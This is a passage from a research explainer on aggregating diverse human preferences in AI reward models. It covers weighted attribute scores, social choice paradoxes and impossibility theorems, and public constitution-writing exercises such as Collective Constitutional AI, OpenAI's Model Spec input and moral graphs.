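A person's choices may not reveal the problem. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona, and argues that a model trained on such behaviour can't reliably learn the person's values when the choice is hard. The person may have picked a city only because they had to, as in the forced choices that Saravanan, Salla and Kota describe.

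Refusing to trade is different, because the person may have a clear ranking. For example, they may hold that no amount of directness can make up for any loss of safety. If both attributes take whole-number scores from 1 to 10, a weighted sum can imitate this. One point of safety must outweigh the largest possible difference in directness, which is 9 points. If w is the weight on safety and the two weights add up to 1, this requires:

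w > 9(1 − w), so w > 0.9

With scores to one decimal place, the smallest difference in safety is 0.1, and the weight w has to be above about 0.989. A reward model's scores can differ by much less than 0.1, so w has to be even closer to 1. Directness then hardly counts, even when the difference in safety is trivial.

### Limits, priorities and separate scores

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines these evaluations as far as possible, and then decides. The second step can be a weighted sum, but it can also set a minimum for some values, rank the values by priority, or leave some options unranked.

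A minimum, or hard limit, is the simplest of these and the easiest to explain. Its main drawback is that small errors near the limit have large consequences. If the minimum for safety is 5, a response that scores 4.9 is rejected however good it is otherwise, while one that scores 5.1 passes. Somebody also has to decide whose scores to use, since even a constant difference between the groups' scores changes which responses pass. If no response passes, the limit doesn't identify the least bad one.

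A priority ordering compares responses on safety first and considers directness only if they tie. With precise scores, responses almost never tie, so directness would almost never matter. Treating small differences as ties, such as any difference in safety below 1, solves this but can produce a cycle.

| Response | Safety | Directness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 3 |
| B | 5.2 | 5 |
| C | 4.4 | 7 |

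B beats A and C beats B because in each pair the safety scores tie and the more direct response wins. But A beats C on safety, so there is no best response. Sorting safety scores into fixed bands prevents cycles, but two almost identical scores can then fall into different bands.

When a person can't compare the options, a system can keep the scores separate and let the person choose. This is practical for a single important decision but tiresome for every message, and training a model usually requires a definite ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on for the system's role, such as that of an assistant. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that those norms can themselves be impossible to compare. An assistant that should be both honest and kind will sometimes face the same sort of hard choice as the people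 it serves.

None of this resolves disagreement about the scores. For that, each group could have its own scores as well as its own weights:

r_g(x,y) = Σ_k w_gk s_gk(x,y)

Each score s now depends on the group g, so groups no longer share the part of the model that needs the most data. With PrefPalette's 19 attributes and 45 communities, the model would need 855 sets of scores instead of 19. Ali and colleagues' 138 Black participants provided about 690 ratings per attribute. People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Within the six gender, political and ethnic groups, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A group's score can therefore still misrepresent many of its members.

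Developers would also have to decide which differences to respect. A toxicity score fitted to ratings from people with strongly racist beliefs would be low for many prejudiced posts. It might predict those people's judgments accurately, but it would be a bad basis for moderating a forum that other people use.

Splitting the disputed attribute is sometimes better. The participants in the study by Sap and colleagues disagreed about offensiveness, but they could probably have agreed on which posts contained swear words. With separate scores for swearing, dialect and racial prejudice, part of their disagreement would become a difference in how much weight they give each score. But they also disagreed about which posts were racist, so they would still dispute the prejudice score. A separate dialect score would also let users set a weight against African American English, a control that developers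 should not offer.

Separate scores work best when each group can have its own response. When everyone must get the same response, the groups' scores and weights have to be combined, and averaging them can favour one response over another that every group ranks higher.

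## What social choice theory proves when one response must serve everyone

A chatbot can give different answers to people who weight attributes differently, but its developer must make some choices for everyone at once. New users need a default response before the system has any information about them. Safety rules protect people who never use the chatbot, so users can't each set their own. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) also describes a government that wants one system for all its citizens, and compares adopting two to splitting the country.

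Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The rule for combining the preferences can matter as much as the preferences themselves. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with an example of 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

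The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs, a third standard method, picks B. No theorem settles which winner is right, but theorems show what each kind of rule can guarantee.

### Principles as voters

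Conitzer and colleagues suggest that an AI system could treat ethical principles, rather than people, as the voters. People would rank several responses and justify their rankings by stating how well each response satisfies a fixed set of principles. The system would learn to rate responses on each principle and to combine those ratings into an overall one. Given a new prompt, it would in effect use the ratings on each principle as votes on the possible responses.

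The idea comes from decision analysis. In *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986), Kenneth Arrow and Hervé Raynaud treated the criteria in a decision, such as cost and safety, as voters who may rank the options differently. ArmoRM has a similar structure, but it has no step in which people explain a choice in terms of its attributes.

Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 limits what such a vote can do. It covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. If a rule respects unanimity and orders any two options based only on how the voters rank those two, it must be a dictatorship. With principles as voters, a single principle would decide every case. The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum of scores, because scores measure how much better one response is, not just which is better, but the scores have to be on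 comparable scales.

Conitzer and colleagues propose this but don't test it. Besides the problem of who writes the menu, the system has to merge the respondents' conflicting scores and weights into one model.

### Voting on one attribute at a time

One way to merge people's preferences is to let them vote on each attribute and choose the response that wins the most votes. Suppose each person compares responses P and Q on directness, balance and caution, and prefers the one they favour on more attributes.

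| Share of people | Directness | Balance | Caution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | P | P | Q | P |
| 20% | P | Q | P | P |
| 20% | Q | P | P | P |
| 40% | Q | Q | Q | Q |
| **Result** | Q, 60–40 | Q, 60–40 | Q, 60–40 | P, 60–40 |

Q wins on every attribute, yet 60% of people prefer P, a result known as Ostrogorski's paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits the name to Rae and Daudt, who in 1976 described elections where most voters support a party that most voters disagree with on most issues.

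The attribute vote may not be wrong here. If each attribute is worth one point, the 60% prefer P by one point and the 40% prefer Q by three, so Q's average value is higher by 0.6. The attribute vote happens to select the response with the higher average value, even though more people prefer P, which wins the overall vote.

The overall vote can also fail to produce a response that beats all the others. Suppose a third response, M, matches P on directness and balance and Q on caution. M beats P by 60 to 40, and P beats Q by 60 to 40, but Q beats M by 40 to 20 with the rest indifferent. Whichever response the developer picks, it loses to one of the others. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) notes that the only combination of positions that can beat all others is the one that wins every issue. In this example, Q wins every issue but loses to P.

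Halpern and colleagues describe how a maximal lottery can handle such cycles. It picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other response, or mixture of responses, would beat it on average. P, Q and M each get a probability of one third. A chatbot could use a lottery to choose its default style, but a lottery would be a poor way to apply a safety rule, because two people who made the same request could be treated differently.

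### When everyone dislikes the result

Voting on one attribute at a time can also violate unanimity. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, give the example of a town where three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, choosing between candidates A and B for each post.

| | Sheriff | Judge | Fire chief | Cares most about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | B | A | A | sheriff |
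| Voter 2 | A | B | A | judge |
| Voter 3 | A | A | B | fire chief |
| **Winner** | A | A | A | |

Each winner has two thirds of the vote, and each voter gets two of their three choices but loses the post that matters most to them. If they care enough about that post, all three voters would prefer the three losing candidates.

Benoît and Kornhauser study voting rules that fill each post on a team separately. They assume that a voter's choice for one post doesn't depend on who fills the others. They prove that with at least three posts, or with two posts and at least three candidates for one of them, every such rule except a dictatorship can elect a team that everyone likes less than some other team.

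This is because the ballots don't show how much each post matters to each voter. One part of the proof covers voting rules that require different levels of support for different decisions. Suppose a developer needs a simple majority to change a model's tone but a two-thirds majority to change a safety rule, and 60% of people want both changes while 40% want neither. The tone changes and the safety rule stays. If the 60% care more about the safety rule and the 40% care more about the tone, everyone would have preferred to keep the tone and change the safety rule.

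Benoît and Kornhauser acknowledge that an outcome everyone dislikes is unlikely in a large population, because almost any outcome will be somebody's favourite. But they argue that without the guarantee there is still little reason to expect a good result. In another of their examples, voters fill two posts in separate votes and elect a pair that every voter ranks seventh out of nine. About half the voters rank a different pair second, and nobody ranks that pair below fourth.

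Asking people to weight each issue as well as vote on it would supply the missing information. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that some websites that help voters choose a party, such as Smartvote, already try to account for how much each issue matters to a user. But people can exaggerate their weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences if a system decides each prompt by a separate vote. Such votes ignore how strongly people feel, which removes the reward for exaggerating but also allows results like the one in the town election, with prompts in place of posts.

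Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule that ignores how strongly people hold their preferences can, in theory, lose almost all of the best possible average value. The worst case is a small group with a very strong preference facing a large majority with a weak preference for the opposite. They also tested one of these rules, which in effect lets a randomly chosen person decide the response to each prompt, on four datasets of human choices. It lost only a limited share of the best possible average value in each.

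### Averaging the weights and the scores separately

A developer who has weights and scores from each group might average the weights, average the scores, and multiply the results. Suppose one group cares mainly about directness and finds P slightly more direct than Q but much less balanced. The other group cares mainly about balance and finds P slightly more balanced but much less direct. Each score difference below is P's score minus Q's.

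| | Weights (directness, balance) | Score differences | P's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, −3 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | −3, 1 | 0.6 |
| Average weights and scores | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 | −1 |

Both groups prefer P, but the averages favour Q. For each attribute k, with w as the weight and d as the score difference:

average of (w_k · d_k) = (average of w_k) · (average of d_k) + covariance of w_k and d_k

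The covariance is positive when the groups that weight an attribute heavily also give P a better score on it. Here it is 0.8 for each of the two attributes. Multiplying the averages leaves out both covariances, which accounts for the gap of 1.6 between −1 and 0.6.

If every group gives the same scores, the covariance is zero and averaging the weights is safe. The US–German study found that groups' scores differ on some attributes, so a developer can't assume they match. The proposal to treat principles as voters can lead to the same error if the system learns one set of ratings from all respondents and one way of combining them.

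Economists found this problem in group decisions under uncertainty. A person's expected utility is also a sum of products, with each outcome's probability in place of the weight and its value in place of the score. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979), Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered procedures that derive the group's probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and the group's values only from its members' values. If all members agree on the probabilities, the group adopts them. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such a procedure can always respect unanimous preferences only if the group always uses the same member's probabilities. Replacing the average with a median or some other formula doesn't avoid the theorem.

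In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin questioned whether a group decision should always respect unanimity. He argued that agreement counts for less when people reach it for conflicting reasons. Two people may agree to a duel, for example, because each is sure of winning, but they can't both be right.

The groups in the table may be in a similar position. Suppose the attributes were factual accuracy and completeness, and group 1's scores were correct. Group 2 would then be wrong to prefer P, because with its own weights and the correct scores it would favour Q by 2.6. P's average lead across the two groups would be (0.6 − 2.6)/2, or −1, which is also what separate averaging gives. The result is the same if group 2's scores are correct instead, so Q is better on average as long as one group's scores are correct.

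For factual attributes, then, a developer should settle the facts before combining anything. But for directness and balance, often no fact could show that either group is mistaken. Each group's overall preference is then the best available evidence of what serves it, and choosing Q would leave both groups worse off.

### Pooled training and the Borda count

Pooled training uses only people's overall choices, so it avoids separate averaging. Halpern and colleagues show that it ranks responses by their Borda scores in the idealised case where the data includes unlimited comparisons and each response can have any reward. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness.

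The Borda count respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one response to another, the first does at least as well against every alternative and so gets a higher score. But the scores also depend on which alternatives are in the data. In the earlier population, 51% of people rank the direct response P first, the compromise R second and the balanced response Q third, and 49% rank them in the reverse order. The Borda scores are 0.51 for P, 0.50 for R and 0.49 for Q. If we add a paraphrase of Q that everyone finds slightly worse than the original, Q beats it every time. This raises Q's score to 0.66 and puts it first, even though nobody has changed how they rank P, Q and R.

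Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so this is a realistic problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide which responses count as close.

### How a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it can't give each response its own independent reward. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the case in which the reward must be a weighted sum of known attribute scores, which they call linear social choice. Each person ranks the responses using their own weights, and training has to find one set of weights for everybody.

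Suppose people in the earlier population always pick the response they value more and compare all three pairs equally often. P beats R, R beats Q, and P beats Q, each by 51 to 49. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the three responses equally spaced rewards.

| Response | Directness | Balance | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 | 0.027 |
| R | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | −0.027 |

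Directness also falls in equal steps, from 9 to 6.5 to 4, but balance rises in unequal steps. To fit the rewards, the reward model must put a weight of about 0.011 on directness and exactly zero on balance, even though both groups care about balance.

A new response might score 6.4 on directness and 6.9 on balance. The directness group would value it at 6.55 and the balance group at 6.75, so both would prefer it to R, which each values at 6.5. But the reward model would rank it below R because it is slightly less direct. Averaging the two groups' weights, to about 0.50 for each attribute, would put the new response ahead.

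Collecting more comparisons does not always prevent a reversal. Nobody in this example compared the new response with R, but Ge and colleagues prove that a reversal can occur even when everyone has ranked every response in the data. Their construction uses pairs of nearly identical responses. Everyone agrees on the order of one such pair, but the two responses differ so little that getting the order wrong adds very little to the training penalty. Training therefore produces weights that fit the larger differences between other responses, even if those weights reverse the pair.

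The proof covers the Bradley–Terry penalty and a wide range of others, so changing the penalty is unlikely to help. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to more complex reward models. These theorems show that reversals are possible but not how common they are. Perfect unanimity is also rare in practice, but a method that can ignore it may also ignore near-unanimous agreement.

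### A rule that guarantees unanimity

Ge and colleagues first tried penalising the reward model only when it disagreed with the majority on a pair. Training then finds the ranking that matches the majority's choice on every pair, whenever some set of weights can produce it. However, they prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority's preferred response in each pair can guarantee unanimity.

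Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, adds unanimity as a requirement. It works as follows:

1. Give each response a Copeland score, which is the number of other responses it beats by a majority.
2. Rule out every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference.
3. Among the rankings that some set of weights can produce, put the response with the highest possible Copeland score first.
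4. Fill second place in the same way without changing first place, and continue down the list.

At least one ranking always survives the second step, because each person's own ranking agrees with every unanimous preference. The rule also guarantees that a response comes first if a majority ranks it first, and that moving the winner up in someone's ranking can't make it lose. A computer can find the result efficiently using only the unanimous preferences and the majority's preference between each pair of responses.

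In the example, the rule correctly ranks the new response above R. But its full ranking matches that of the 51%, with P first and Q last, and would do so even if the 49% cared far more about the outcome. The rule therefore protects preferences that everybody shares but not those of a large minority.

Ge and colleagues present theoretical results and don't train a model with the rule. The rule ranks only the responses in the data, and many sets of weights may produce the same ranking, so it doesn't determine how a model should score new responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) tests an algorithm on synthetic and real preferences. It reports fewer violations of unanimity and majority preferences than with a linear Bradley–Terry model, though the algorithm doesn't rule them out.

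### Averaging overall values and the problem of scale

A simpler method always respects unanimous preferences. A developer can calculate each group's overall value for a response from that group's own weights and scores, and then average these values. If every group values P above Q, P's average is also higher. In the table of two groups with opposite weights, it is higher by 0.6. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports this approach. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that a collective preference must be a weighted sum of individual values if it meets the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

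The problem is again that the result depends on the scale of each group's values. In the running example, P has a slightly higher average than Q. If the balance group's values were twice as large, its members would still rank the responses the same way, but the averages would become 8.38 for P and 9.32 for Q. Changes of scale can't overturn a unanimous preference, but they can determine the result in almost any other case.

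Fitting each group's values to its choices doesn't put those values on a common scale. Under Bradley–Terry, a group whose members answer consistently would get larger values, and therefore more influence, than one whose members hesitate. Making each group's weights add up to 1 prevents this but assumes that every group cares equally about the outcome. A developer has to decide whether that assumption is fair, because choices between responses can't show how much each group cares.

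### Choosing an explicit rule across groups

Once groups are on a common scale, a single formula with one parameter, p, covers the average, the worst-off rule and the options between them. If a_g is group g's share of the population and r_g is its value for a response, the collective value is:

(Σ_g a_g · r_g^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

When p is 1, the formula is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives more influence to groups with low values. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes a weighted product, known as Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off group counts. These are the results for P and Q in the running example.

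| Rule | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (average) | 6.02 | 5.98 | P |
| p = 0.5 | 5.963 | 5.957 | P |
| p → 0 (Nash welfare) | 5.90 | 5.93 | Q |
| p → −∞ (worst-off group) | 4.8 | 5.2 | Q |

As long as all values are positive, every rule with a finite p respects unanimity. Nash welfare has the further advantage that doubling one group's values doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies the result for every response by the same amount. Adding a constant to a group's values can still change the ranking, so someone has to decide what counts as zero for each group.

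Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, apply this formula to the attributes within each group. The groups share the attribute scores, but each has its own weights, p and minimum acceptable result. The aim is a model whose average scores satisfy every group, or come as close as possible. At each step, the method finds the nearest scores that would satisfy every group, uses the direction towards them as attribute weights, and combines ready-made models for the separate attributes with those weights. Once those models exist, the method needs no further training.

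The method was tested with two invented groups, one using p = 0.5 and the other caring only about its lowest score. It was compared with a model trained to maximise the lowest of several values. With harmlessness and humour as the attributes, the method came closer to satisfying both groups at three of the five sets of weights. With harmlessness and helpfulness, it did so at four of the five. But in the helpfulness test, the second group required only that neither score be negative, which the first group's requirement already ensured. That test effectively had only one group, so the evidence that the method can reconcile two groups is fairly weak.

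Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treat countries as groups in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained a small language model to predict how a typical group would answer 2,554 survey questions. A separate predictor for each country scored the model's output, and they compared ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, the highest, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far.

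They report that the adaptive rule was consistently fairer than the others, with competitive accuracy. On two of the measures, its fairness index was about 0.99, where 1 means every country has the same score. But a model that served every country equally badly would also get 1. The adaptive rule also switches to the plain average whenever the index reaches 0.9, so it may have used the average for much of the training. Predicting survey answers is also a different task from writing one response that people in every country can accept.

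The best evidence about real people comes from Wojtowicz and colleagues, who fitted weights to the choices of Community Alignment annotators. They then calculated how well different rules for choosing between two responses would serve each person. Maximising average value and pooled training each left some people worse off than a random choice would have.

They therefore tested a rule that maximises average value while keeping everyone above a minimum, by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. The rule worked as intended, but the average fell as the minimum rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people, because this required choices that many others disliked.

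Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what those people want. A minimum could protect a religious minority from a default that treats its beliefs with contempt. It could also protect someone who wants the model to show that contempt, and the formula can't distinguish between them. The calculation, which doesn't involve training a language model, relies on people's fitted weights for 15 attributes, so it can't protect anyone from a harm those attributes don't measure.

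## Collective Constitutional AI and later public exercises: who writes the attribute list

Researchers chose the attributes for ArmoRM and PrefPalette. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, let about 1,000 Americans help choose the list instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team gathered the public's principles and trained a model on them.

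The exercise builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a list of written principles called a constitution. A language model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." These choices replace human judgments of harmlessness in training. A principle works much like an attribute. Because each comparison uses one principle drawn at random, the number of principles on a subject works like that subject's weight.

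### How 1,127 statements became 75 principles

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on possible rules for a chatbot, using an online platform called Polis. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own rules. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person. The organisers' choices affected the outcome at every stage, starting with who took part.

The sample matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography, but not in race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The filter probably excluded many people with little interest in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed that it wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT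 by March 2023, but many of those people may not have recently discussed or read about generative AI.

The organisers then wrote 21 seed statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made little difference among the 275 statements left after moderation. But nine of the 21 appear nearly word for word in the final list, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants might have proposed these anyway, since most people oppose torture and slavery. The final list contains no close copy of any of the eight seeds that the organisers had tagged as potentially controversial.

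Moderators removed about three quarters of the statements, mostly because they were duplicates or were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. The organisers counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot could not report anything. Many AI systems in 2026 can send messages and use other software, so the same statement would now deserve a vote.

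To choose among the remaining statements, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one almost twice as large as the other. The score for statement s is:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.69. If 86% of each group agree, it scores 0.74, even though the first statement has slightly more support overall. The cut-off was 0.723, so every principle needed more than 72% agreement in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. It required more than a majority, but the principles would still govern people who voted against them. The formula also protects only the groups that Polis finds, so a small religious community whose members voted like the larger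 group on most issues would have had no separate say.

The cut-off came from Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, because they expected training to work best with a list of similar length. The median statement scored 0.70, so many statements were close to the cut-off. Each received about 140 votes on average, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group, which implies a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on that group's agreement, so whether a statement near the cut-off was included could easily depend on chance.

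Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, leaving 75 principles. They merged duplicates so that a theme wouldn't gain influence just because many people had suggested it. Even so, at least eight principles concern truth or accuracy, while disability and privacy have one each, and participants never voted on those proportions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every principle the same importance and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

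### How the public's list and model differed from Anthropic's

The two constitutions share about half their concepts. The public's list puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. It has no close match for Anthropic's principles about medical advice or suitability for children. Anthropic's list has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, but the public's has none, even though one of the seed statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives.

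The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The last two rows of the table show Elo ratings calculated from people's choices between the models' responses.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

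The harmlessness gap is only just statistically significant and means people would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

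None of these tests directly measures whether a model follows its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for specific principles. A few examples suggest that the principles had an effect, though not always one that voters would have wanted. The public's list includes "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. People who wanted a chatbot that isn't scary probably didn't mean to rule out horror stories. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour before they vote.

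Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution for its products, but in March 2024 it added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the exercise.

### Consensus is the wrong test for adjustable attributes

Participants mostly agreed with one another, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of common ground. But participants didn't have to choose between rules, so they could support both honesty and kindness without saying which should take priority when the two conflict.

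Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and drafted rules for groups of AI systems, but the agents agreed at the first opportunity. To study real disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another.

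The consensus score also removes whatever the groups disagree about. One statement in the 2023 exercise put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither scored high enough to be included, so the final list doesn't address the question.

Leaving out such statements makes sense if one model must serve everyone. But if people will set their own weights, the attributes they disagree about are the most useful to include. People can give a listed attribute a weight of zero if they don't care about it, but they can't weight one that was left off the list.

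### OpenAI's Model Spec and the moral graph

OpenAI took a different approach to public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, explained the rankings and wrote criteria for judging the responses, but did not review the Model Spec itself.

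A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched fairly often without the document. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or not feasible. The reviewers considered risks that a person judging a single response can't see, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation, and that is a good reason not to follow the rankings automatically. But participants had no vote on the result, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't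 check the final proposals with them.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to find the values behind people's opinions. Each of 500 Americans chose one of three questions put to a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another was from a parent whose son refused to do homework, and the third was about the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when answering, and summarised this as a value. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about their experiences until it could identify a value behind it.

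GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. Their majority judgments link the values into a moral graph. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. If people consider value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, some of the support passes from A through B to C, even if nobody compared A with C. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. It selects the highest-ranked value for each kind of situation, so nobody has to set general weights.

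When the researchers showed participants where their value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. The process also scored better on questions about trust and representation than two Polis exercises they ran for comparison. The researchers criticise public constitutions for vague principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which seems hard for a model to apply. But their own method limits what people can say by recording only what fits the researchers' definition of a value. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that participants could be swayed by the biases of GPT-4, which wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom.

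| Exercise | Who took part | What they could propose | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | About 1,000 Americans familiar with generative AI | Rules for a chatbot | An experimental model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | Rankings, reasons and criteria for selected prompts | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | Values relevant to one of three questions | A moral graph, but no trained model |

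### Public input in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and acknowledges external reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen named reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Outside reviewers can notice omissions, but fifteen invited people are not a sample of the public. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the 2023 exercise proved public participation feasible but that the principles governing AI still lack democratic authorisation. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment.

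In a newer study of ways to involve more people, Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, had 746 people help set a budget for AI safety in three ways. They joined a discussion with AI agents, had an agent interview them and speak on their behalf, or gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but being represented by an agent still closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The researchers had chosen the four priorities in the budget, so participants could only decide how to weight them. In separate simulations, telling an agent to write longer messages gave the person it represented more influence.

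*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep disagreements on the list for publicly owned national models, with Denmark as the example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, and a later review could make the minority's version the main one. A model could present both positions, or use the minority's version where it applies. Contested provisions would also be well suited to personal weights.

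In a simulation of the plan's resistance to sabotage, the constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. The result therefore depends heavily on who picks that body. Beltoft and colleagues accept that whoever designs a public process makes value judgments before the public is involved.

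### What a missing or split attribute does

Leaving an attribute off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero for everyone. Suppose the list omits privacy, and two responses score the same on every listed attribute, but one reveals a stranger's home address. Everybody might prefer the other response, yet every possible set of weights produces a tie. If the response with the address instead scores slightly higher on directness, anyone who gives directness a positive weight will get that response.

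Splitting an attribute can also change the result. Suppose every attribute has a weight of 1, and a response scores 2 points higher than the alternative on helpfulness and 1.2 points lower on safety. The response wins by 0.8 points. If the list's author then replaces safety with two attributes, such as avoiding dangerous instructions and avoiding encouragement of risk, and the response scores 1.2 points lower on both, it loses by 0.4 points.

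| List | Helpfulness | Safety | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safety attribute | +2 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Two safety attributes | +2 | −1.2 and −1.2 | −0.4 |

The response goes from winning to losing, although neither response has changed. If the weights must add up to 1, the totals become 0.4 and −0.13, and the outcome is the same. Users could undo the split by giving each safety attribute half the original weight, but they would have to realise they needed to. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988) that people tend to give an objective more total weight when it is broken into parts.

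The public constitution has the same problem. Its eight principles on truth and accuracy account for about 11% of random draws. If the organisers had merged them into one, that principle would have accounted for about 1.5%. If each principle counted as a voter, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, splitting one would add a vote. Editing a list can therefore change the weights unintentionally.

### Sen and Nussbaum on fixed lists

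Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum had a similar dispute. Both judge quality of life by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in politics. They disagree about whether philosophers should set out a definite list of capabilities.

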